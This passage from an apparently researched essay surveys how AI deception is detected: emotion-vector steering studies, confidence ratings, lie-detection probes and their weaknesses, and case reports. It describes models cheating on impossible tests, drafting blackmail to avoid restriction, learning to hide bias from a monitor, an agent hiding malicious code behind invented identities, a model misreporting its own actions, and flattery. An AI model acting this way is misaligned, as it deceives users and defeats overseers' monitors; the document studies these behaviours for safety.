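In all these experiments, the AI was instructed to deceive, and most real users will never meet a chatbot with a prompt like the ones above. But a model can also become misleading without being told to deceive. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a language model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing. Later research has looked at related effects of such training, including sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and validate what they already think. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues that links sycophantic AI to greater dependence on it.

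People might find these unplanned errors harder to resist than the instructed ones. When GPT-4.5 had to defend an answer that it would normally reject, it sometimes contradicted itself or conceded. A model that gives the same wrong answer because of its training has no such conflict. Jones and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the truth advantage. In their experiments, the true answer was generally also the one that the model would have given if asked neutrally, so the advantage may go to that answer whether or not it is true. If so, on questions that the model gets wrong by itself, the advantage would disappear or even go to the false answer.

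The effects of long use are just as uncertain. Participants spent a few minutes with an unfamiliar adviser, and the researchers measured their beliefs straight afterwards. Over several months, a user might learn a chatbot's weaknesses by following its advice and seeing the results, or might grow attached to it and check its advice less. Career or diet advice can take a long time to prove right or wrong, and when it fails the cause is often unclear. People who rely on a chatbot for it may therefore go for long periods without the feedback that made participants in these experiments more careful.

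## Traces of deception in a model's words and internal states

Even without feedback, a user could protect herself if a model's lies read differently from its honest answers. According to cue theories, human lies might show because of arousal, emotion, mental effort and attempted control. All four depend on facts about people that may not hold for a language model.

### What could carry over

Arousal has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot that writes text, because the chatbot has neither a voice nor a body. If software reads the answer aloud, the speech system determines the pitch.

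Emotion is a more plausible source of such traces. A model learns from text in which people express fear, guilt and delight, and it may represent those emotions internally in a way that affects what it writes. But developers also train its tone, so an emotion may not show in its writing as it would in a person's.

A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text it adds, so a false "No accidents" takes no more computation than a true one. However, many newer models write a *chain of thought*, a set of working notes, before they answer. A lie might need longer notes, which a user would notice as a delay. Difficult questions and busy servers also cause delays, though, and delay is a poor cue to lying even in people. The content of the notes can be much more revealing than their length, but chatbots often hide or summarise them.

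Controlling their manner takes people attention, because they have to manage their face and voice while keeping their story straight. A model's manner is part of the text it generates anyway, and in the Turing tests a few lines of instruction were enough to replace it.

### Emotion without emotional wording

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for emotions inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity associated with an emotion such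 as desperation.

The vectors seem to respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. The researchers changed only the number of milligrams in a user's message about taking Tylenol, and the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became dangerous. They stress that this does not show that the model feels anything.

The researchers could also *steer* the model by adding a vector to its activations while it worked. In one experiment, the model had to write programs for tests that no legitimate program could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from desperation and about 70% when steered strongly towards it.

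One of these tasks was to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. Most of the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could pass the tests even though it would give wrong sums for other lists. In one transcript where steering toward desperation led the model to use the formula, Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear sign of desperation or any other emotion. Steering the model away from calm also increased cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), steering toward desperation increased cheating just as much, "in some cases with no visible emotional markers".

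In another test, the model played a company's email assistant and learned that an executive who was about to restrict it was having an affair. In one run without steering, the "desperate" vector was highly active while an early version of the model decided to blackmail him. It drafted a polite, businesslike threat that mentioned "sensitive personal information" and proposed discussing the restrictions. The model stated the plan openly in its notes, but the executive would have seen only the email.

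Neither cheating on a test nor blackmail is a lie in itself. The researchers judged that the text lacked emotion by reading selected transcripts, and did not test whether readers could detect any. They also induced the cheating by artificially steering the model. Still, these cases show that an internal state can promote misconduct without showing in the text.

Looking for nervousness could mislead. When the researchers steered the model away from nervousness, it blackmailed more often, and its reasoning became more confident, with few moral reservations. The emotion vectors also mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, so the model may have no continuing fear to hide.

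Warmth is more closely connected with misleading answers. One user in the tests believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The model normally explained politely that this was probably coincidence, but when the researchers steered it with the "loving" vector, it suggested that the user might be painting with "extraordinary intuition". Warmth is still a poor warning sign, because the same vector was active when users mentioned a daughter's first steps or a dog's death, where a kind reply is appropriate.

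After the training that turned the model into an assistant, vectors for reflective and gloomy emotions were more active, and those for playful and enthusiastic ones were less active. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally charged messages (r = .90), which suggests that training altered the model's manner in general. If a chatbot sounds subdued to a user, its training may be the reason.

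### Confidence

People who lie sound slightly more uncertain than people who tell the truth. In RogueAI, the deceptive chatbot also hedged more, though its instructions may have caused this. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) investigated confidence more directly by separating belief from commitment, which usually go together. After each answer, the model rated from 0 to 1 how likely the answer was to be true (its *reported belief*) and how firmly it could defend the answer (its *commitment*).

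The main experiments used three openly available models and three collections of questions and scenarios. Some prompts asked for a false answer. Others did not, but many of the scenarios pressured the model to mislead someone. Another model read the reasoning and answers and judged which were deceptive.

Results from one of the models, Qwen3-32B, show how easily a liar's manner can change. When the prompt asked for a false answer that seemed honest, the model's deceptive answers to one set of scenarios had an average commitment of 0.44 and an average belief of 0.07. Adding an instruction to express the greatest certainty raised commitment to 0.85, while belief stayed low at 0.05. Part of the increase may come from the model following the instruction, which also told it to report high confidence. But in a separate test, answers with higher commitment also sounded more confident to readers.

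When the prompt was neutral and did not ask for a false answer, deceptive answers from Qwen and a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 0.22 to 0.49 lower on belief than other answers, but only 0.02 to 0.18 lower on commitment. The table shows how well each rating distinguished Qwen's deceptive answers from its other answers.

| Collection | AUC using low belief | AUC using low commitment |
|---|---|---|
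| DeceptionBench | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| MASK | 0.86 | 0.72 |

An AUC of 0.73 is well above guessing, so a deceptive answer may sound a little less sure than an honest one. However, this figure comes from the model's own ratings, which a reader would have to infer from the text. Instructing the model to be persuasive could also reduce the difference. For Qwen, this instruction increased the commitment of deceptive answers by 0.10 to 0.17 without detectably changing how many answers were deceptive.

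Confidence may also mislead readers. Asad and colleagues showed student volunteers two deceptive answers to the same prompt and asked which they would be more likely to follow. The volunteers chose the answer with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons. Both answers were deceptive, so this doesn't mean that people prefer lies to truths. The volunteers may also have chosen the answers with higher commitment because those answers had better arguments.

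A model's low belief in its own answer is the more useful sign, but someone has to ask the model to rate the answer. When the researchers showed Qwen and GLM their own answers in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions, the models gave deceptive answers an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 and other answers 0.77 to 0.81. A user could do something similar by pasting an answer into a new chat and asking how likely it is to be true. This might expose a falsehood that the model can recognise and that nothing in the new chat prompts it to defend. It would not expose a hallucination that the model rates as true in both chats, or a true statement that leaves out the crash.

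The method also failed on some models that researchers had trained to answer falsely after an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name in the question. Two of these models gave their false answers average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87. For one of them, a version of Qwen, the confidence measures had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56, about the same as guessing. Asad and colleagues write that such models behave as though they believe what training taught them.

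### Unrelated questions

An older method, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for signs of a lie in what the model writes next. To test the answer "No accidents", a researcher would:

1. ask the model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the car;
2. record, for each one, how much more probable the model makes "yes" than "no";
3. enter these numbers into a classifier trained on the same questions after known lies and known truths.

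The researcher doesn't need to know whether the car has crashed. The method might work because a model's next words depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so after writing a lie, the model may keep writing as a dishonest speaker would, even on other subjects.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that a classifier built by Pacchiardi and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.76 on lies that served a goal and showed promise on kinds of lie outside its training data. A person reading the answers would have little chance of doing the same, because the classifier uses small differences in probability across dozens of questions.

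### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its words. Suppose a model had only two activations, which average 3 and 1 when it lies and 1 and 2 when it tells the truth. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives 2 and −1, so a simple probe would double the first activation and subtract the second. The average lie would score 5 and the average truth 0. A new answer with activations of 2.5 and 1 would score 4, which is closer to the average lie. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, and researchers have to choose the layer, the training examples and the score at which the probe flags an answer.

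That last choice strongly affects how many lies a probe catches. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code that set the alarm threshold. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then compared this probe (the "Apollo probe") and the unrelated questions with a probe of their own. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and their probe examines the activations as the model answers yes or no. The probe is meant to work even if the model denies the lie, since the training examples include some models that confess and others that keep lying.

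They tested the detectors on two kinds of lie. For the first, they told models to give false answers to trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. For the second, they trained models to hide something. One set of models, for example, treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The table gives median results. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 50%.

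| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |

On trained lies, the Apollo probe had an AUC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 52%, because the researchers set its threshold to flag only 1% of ordinary answers. The probe ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but few lies scored high enough to be flagged. Under the bell-curve model, a detector with an AUC of 0.75 could reach a balanced accuracy of 68% with the best threshold. With a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, it would catch only about 8% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 54%.

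Training explains only part of the poor results. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to produce the same secret about gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were still near chance, which suggests that both methods detect this kind of lie poorly however it arises. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 85% on the prompted version, so training probably explains its decline.

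More encouragingly, instructed lies were easier to detect in more capable models. Across 31 models, all the detectors tended to do better on models that scored higher on a general capability index (correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). The researchers did not test whether this holds for trained lies.

The best detector of trained lies was another language model, which read the whole transcript, including the chain of thought, and achieved a balanced accuracy of 82%. In the gender experiment, the model often wrote in its notes that it knew the user's gender and should deny it. People can read such notes without being good at spotting a suspicious manner, but this works only if the developer reveals the notes and they reflect what the model is doing.

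### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions were near chance on most of the seven sets in Liars' Bench at the usual 1% threshold.

In the hardest set, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question although an earlier test showed that it does. Many of these lies and many honest replies to other questions are the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," so nobody could tell them apart by tone or wording.

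On this set, one of the benchmark's probes had an AUC of 0.12 for Llama-3.3-70B, meaning it tended to score honest answers above lies. Reversing the probe's scores would give an AUC of 0.88, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled lies. A similar probe on a middle layer ranked the answers well but flagged none of the lies at the usual threshold.

Good scores can be misleading too. Of the Llama model's 139 lies in this set, 125 were denials of knowledge, while many of its honest answers were not denials. Labeling every denial a lie would give an AUC of 0.92 without using the model's internal states. A probe with a similar score might just be responding to the words "I do not know".

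To rule this out, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that used the identical sentence. They first tried a probe built from the difference between the model's activations when it played liars and when it played honest characters. On the Llama model, this probe did no better than probes pointing in random directions.

They then built a probe to detect whether the model knew the answer. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denial after each one. They used the difference in average activations between the two groups as the probe. It separated lies from identically worded honest answers in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth.

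This approach resembles Levine's advice to judge content in context, because it compares the model's text with evidence of the information it had, but it is not yet reliable. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors with false alarms limited to 1% of the honest answers in each set, and none caught as many as half of any model's lies.

### Whether the test model is really lying

Researchers can measure a lie detector's accuracy only if they know which answers are lies. Smith and colleagues, in their critique of tests for deception detectors, describe a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. Those wrong answers may be a habit rather than a strategy to deceive. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts its usual one may not be a lie.

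These objections affect how to interpret the models that reported high belief in their false answers after a trigger. If those models treat the answers as true, they are giving users false answers without lying, and their high reported belief does not show that low belief fails as a sign of lying.

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide things, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to deny. One earlier model, trained to believe that its user was female, assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations.

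For their own models, they looked for the hidden belief in the chain of thought and also gave some of the models tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's ending depends on the speaker's gender. Across these tasks, the versions built on two successive Qwen models used the intended gender 60% and 78% of the time. These results are better evidence of a hidden belief than a single false denial.

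But showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can expose some other way, which leaves out the best-hidden ones. In this study, the researchers kept only examples where the notes showed the belief, which favored the detector that read the notes. Its 82% would probably be lower for a model whose notes did not mention the secret.

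Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal, with 95% confidence". The detectors may still be useful alongside other auditing methods, because even a rough signal can suggest what to investigate.

### Training a cue away

A prompt could remove signs of lying such as RogueAI's hedges. Anyone who wanted a more convincing liar could also train away any sign that researchers published, by rewarding the model for answers without it. Training on human approval could weaken even a sign nobody knew about, since raters approve less of lies they notice than of lies they miss. A cue that works today may therefore stop working even if the model lies just as often.

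Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which a model summarised loan applications and was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, so its summaries stayed biased without mentioning nationality, and the monitor missed the bias. It is unclear whether the model planned this or simply acquired a habit.

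Developers might also use detectors in training to make models less deceptive, an idea for which Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cundy and Gleave. But a model penalized for detected lies can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by lying in ways the detector misses.

Imagine that an undetected lie earns a car-selling chatbot one point more than an honest answer, while a detected lie earns two points less. If the detector catches a share q of lies, the average gain from lying is

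(1 − q) × 1 − q × 2 = 1 − 3q.

Lying gains points on average only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. If it catches 90%, the average lie loses 1.7 points, so training should favour honesty. But if it catches only 10% of lies by omission, a chatbot that happens to leave out a crash will gain 0.7 points on average, and training will encourage it to do so again. The result depends less on the detector's average accuracy than on whether the model comes across a kind of deception that the detector often misses.

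The detector would report fewer lies in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell from its score whether the model had become honest or evasive. To find out, the developer would need evidence that wasn't used in training, such as a second detector or a check of the answers against accident records. Some developers might prefer to use their best detector only for testing.

Internal states are harder for an outsider to disguise than wording, but training can change them too. Cooney and colleagues did not train any models to evade their detectors, so even their low scores may overstate how well the detectors would work on a model trained to do so. Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors for early warnings of misconduct, but cautions that training a model not to express emotions could teach it to mask them.

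This argument applies to signs that a liar can avoid while still telling the lie. A contradiction between "No accidents" and the accident register is not such a sign, because it disappears only if the chatbot changes its answer or someone alters the record.

### What people do with a detector's verdict

Even an accurate detector helps only if people use it well. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, using accounts that people had written about subjects such as surgery and car accidents. Some of the accounts contained lies.

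The 373 participants each judged ten accounts. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful, and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The detector was fictitious, so the researchers could set its accuracy, which was 89% for some participants and 54% for others. The analysis included only people who could recall the detector's accuracy afterwards.

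The accurate detector had an AUC of 0.90, but people who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76. Under the bell-curve model, an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 69%, whereas someone who copied every verdict would have been right 89% of the time. People who saw the poor detector's verdicts had an AUC of 0.57, not significantly different from the detector's own 0.54.

Participants mostly resisted accusations. When the accurate detector labelled an account deceptive, they moved its rating an average of 17 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale, but they moved the rating only 3 points towards "deceptive" when it labelled an account truthful. They also departed further from the detector's accusations when its confidence was higher.

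Some of this could be an effect of the scale, since anyone who avoids extreme ratings will differ most from extreme verdicts. But that should affect both kinds of verdict. Loconte and colleagues also measured the size of the differences regardless of direction, and it grew with the detector's confidence only for accusations.

They suggest that people presume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone. Overconfidence also seems to have contributed. People who thought they were better than the detector departed further from its verdicts, and even those with the accurate detector rated their own performance slightly above the detector's on average.

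An earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) had a similar result. A computer classifier was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its judgments. In a 2024 study by von Schenk and colleagues, people who chose to see a detector's verdicts were more likely to follow its accusations than people who were shown them automatically. Whether people choose to receive the advice may therefore matter as well as how accurate it is.

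These studies concern lies by people. Users might accept accusations against a chatbot more readily, since they have less reason to worry about insulting it, but they might also trust those accusations too much. The accurate detector deserved trust in Loconte and colleagues' experiment partly because lies were common there. If only one statement in a hundred were a lie, only about 8% of its accusations would be right.

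## How deception by deployed AI systems has come to light

In an experiment, researchers know which answers are deceptive, so they can count how many people notice. Nobody has a list of the deceptive answers AI systems give in ordinary use, but reports of individual cases often record who noticed the deception and how. The table sorts five cases from 2025 and 2026 by what exposed them. Only two involved products on sale at the time. Of the other three, one happened during a government test, one was a university experiment, and one involved a model that was never released to the public.

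| What exposed it | What the system did | People it misled | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Posed as various people on a Reddit forum | Forum users | About four months |
| Checking facts | Made up information (OpenAI's o3) | Its users | Unknown |
| Checking facts, then logs | Used fake identities to promote malicious code | A student, for a while | About a day and a half |
| Testing | Misreported its own actions (GPT-6.1 Astra) | No public users | Unknown |
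| Style | Flattered people (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT users | About five days |

### Disclosure by the researchers

Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has 3.8 million members, post opinions and invite others to argue against them. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments.

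Many of the comments used invented identities. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, others as a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to the moderators' announcement, reproduced in full in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), a language model also guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the people who had posted opinions, so that the replies could appeal to them personally.

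The experiment came to light because the researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, as a planned step in their study. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and announced the experiment to the forum's users on 26 April. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, but thirteen were still active. The announcement doesn't give the exact violations, so the removals may have had nothing to do with how the comments read.

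Some users may have had suspicions, but they apparently could not normally accuse a commenter of being a bot, since the moderators had to explain that a forum rule would not stop people from discussing the fake accounts under the announcement. Users also had little to check, because they could not look up what happened to an anonymous stranger at the age of 15.

According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers reviewed every comment by hand, before or after it appeared, to make sure it was not harmful. They argued that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the use of AI. They knew what the accounts were claiming, so it seems natural to call them the deceivers, like the car dealer who writes a false claim into a chatbot's prompt. Unlike most deceivers, they planned to confess. A company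 or government running the same accounts would have no reason to write to the moderators, and its comments might have stayed up much longer.

### Checking facts

After OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 in 2025, some users caught it making things up. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of them, Peter Wildeford, who complained that the model tried to "sneak fabricated info" into drafts of his emails. People are well placed to catch false claims in their own emails because they usually know the facts, but less so when they ask o3 to do something they couldn't do themselves.

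"Sneak" implies a purpose, but the model may simply have hallucinated. Wildeford's complaint is good evidence of falsehood and weak evidence of deception.

An incident in July 2026 provides better evidence of purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that it could finish the exercise through a real open-source program called myNetwork. It proposed an update to the program and hid malicious code in the update.

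Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the code while looking for software projects to contribute to, and posted a warning. The agent replied that the update was harmless. It then used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany called Lena Brandt, to agree with its own reply.

NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that these replies made Demir wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked again. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The program's maintainer rejected the update for security reasons. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent's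 attempt lasted 34 hours.

Demir was right that the claims were false and that their author meant to mislead him, but he mistook the author for a human. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. Some judges in the Turing tests made a similar mistake when they took ELIZA's rudeness as a sign that it was human.

The accounts' detailed, confident explanations made Demir doubt his correct conclusion, and Brandt's support looked like a second opinion although it came from the same source as the first. The code settled the matter, but this evidence could have been lost because the agent could edit its own proposal. After Demir's warning, it altered the code to look harmless, but he had already seen the original. It is wise to save a copy of a suspicious statement or file before objecting if its author can change it.

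AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) emphasises that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive. The agent also changed its story under pressure, at one point claiming that the malicious code was left over from private testing. Smith and colleagues recommend checking whether behaviour changes with the circumstances, and by that test the agent's deception looks more like strategy than habit.

According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it treated Demir as part of the exercise, it was behaving more like a player bluffing in a game than like a fraudster, though Demir would have faced the same false claims either way.

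### Logs

AISI discovered the incident separately on 28 July, when its own security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The agent's records showed that it had researched the project's maintainers, invented the people who defended it, and considered starting again under a new identity, none of which Demir could see from the discussion page. With these records, AISI could identify the author as an AI agent and connect its false statements to the task it was trying to complete.

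But the monitoring system reacted to unusual traffic, not to the agent's lies, and did so three days after the unsanctioned activity began. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. An agent that told the same lies without producing unusual traffic might not have set off an alert.

### Tests before release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out.

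False reports by an AI system about its own actions are harder for a user to catch than false statements about the world. Suppose a car buyer asks an AI agent to search the accident register, and it replies, "I checked the register and found no accidents." If the agent never opened the register but the car happens to be undamaged, a buyer who looks the car up will find that the answer was right and won't discover the false report. To discover it, the buyer would need a log of what the agent did. Developers can compare a model's report with such a log during testing, but a user who delegates a long task may read only the final summary.

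The public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra is thin. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short partly in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". That description could cover careless reports as well as deceptive ones. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

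The press accounts also don't give the rate at which either model misreported its actions. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is already in use, and knowing that the new model was worse isn't enough to estimate how often Astra gives users false reports.

### Tone across many conversations

In one case, users did notice the tone. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

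After an update, GPT‑4o flattered its users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model uncritically praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called its responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". The flattery counts as deception under Park and colleagues' broad definition, but there is no sign that the model planned to mislead anyone.

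A more detailed account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the change to several adjustments in training that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Flattery on this scale is easier to see than a single lie because people can compare many replies. Suppose that the update shifted some feature of the model's tone by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the difference in vocal pitch between human liars and truth-tellers. Someone trying to tell from one reply whether it came from the new version could be right at most 54% of the time. The average of *n* independent replies varies less than a single reply, by a factor of √*n*, so the same shift becomes 0.2 × √*n* standard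 deviations:

| Replies compared | Size of the shift | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 54% |
| 100 | 2 | 84% |
| 400 | 4 | 98% |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so there were many replies. But if a car dealer's chatbot lies in one answer out of 100, and the lie shifts the tone of that answer by 0.2, the average tone across all its answers shifts by only 0.002. Collecting more of its answers would mostly add honest ones.

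Two other features of the GPT-4o update made its flattery easy to notice. The change was sudden, so regular users could compare the chatbot with the one they had used the week before, which they could not have done if it had flattered them from the start. People could also judge the content of the praise. A user who submitted an idea she knew was terrible and was told it was brilliant would know that the praise was false, whatever its tone.

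Many users liked the flattery, however. Before the release, OpenAI had given the update to a small number of people, and their reactions seemed positive. Its automated tests of behaviour also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model before release, reported that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

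The testers' reaction is the best evidence in these cases that a sense of a model's manner can be useful. They noticed something the measurements had missed, though they did not specifically identify it as sycophancy. But they were specialists who could compare the update with earlier versions over many conversations. OpenAI also does not say how often testers have the same feeling about updates that turn out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their next warning.

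Even users who correctly judged that the model had started to flatter them could not have told from this which of its answers were false. In the experiments with AI advisers, too, flattery did not reliably indicate a wrong answer.

### Deception that nobody reports

A deception that nobody discovers leaves no case report. Five known cases could be most of the deceptions that have occurred or a tiny fraction of them, so they can't provide a detection rate.

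Reports of discovered deceptions can't be used to tell which method of discovery works best, because the number of reports also depends on how common each kind of deception is. Suppose 1,000 deceptions leave evidence someone could check, another 100 show only in the system's tone, and people discover 10% of each kind. There will be 100 reports of discovery by checking and 10 by tone, although both methods work equally well. Surveys in which people recall how they discovered a human lie have the same problem.

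Selective publication further skews which cases become known. Demir could point to malicious code that AISI and Reuters could confirm. A user who stops trusting a chatbot because it sounds evasive may be right, but she has no evidence to show a journalist. News outlets also prefer dramatic cases, and a company that finds deception in its own tests can decide whether to announce it.

AISI's incident is unusual because the institute knows how many runs it conducted. After the alert, it reviewed all 122 and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These occurred in ten runs, or about 8% of the total. That rate measures how often agents overstepped their task under unusual conditions, and not every such action was deceptive. The rate could also be too low if the review missed any actions. AISI is now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that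 "may have gone unnoticed".

Estimating how often people notice deception in ordinary settings requires knowing about the deceptions independently of whether anyone noticed them. The Zurich researchers knew which comments an AI had written, so they could have counted how many led a user to reply that the author seemed to be a bot or to report the account to the moderators. That count would be a minimum, since it would miss users who had doubts but said nothing.
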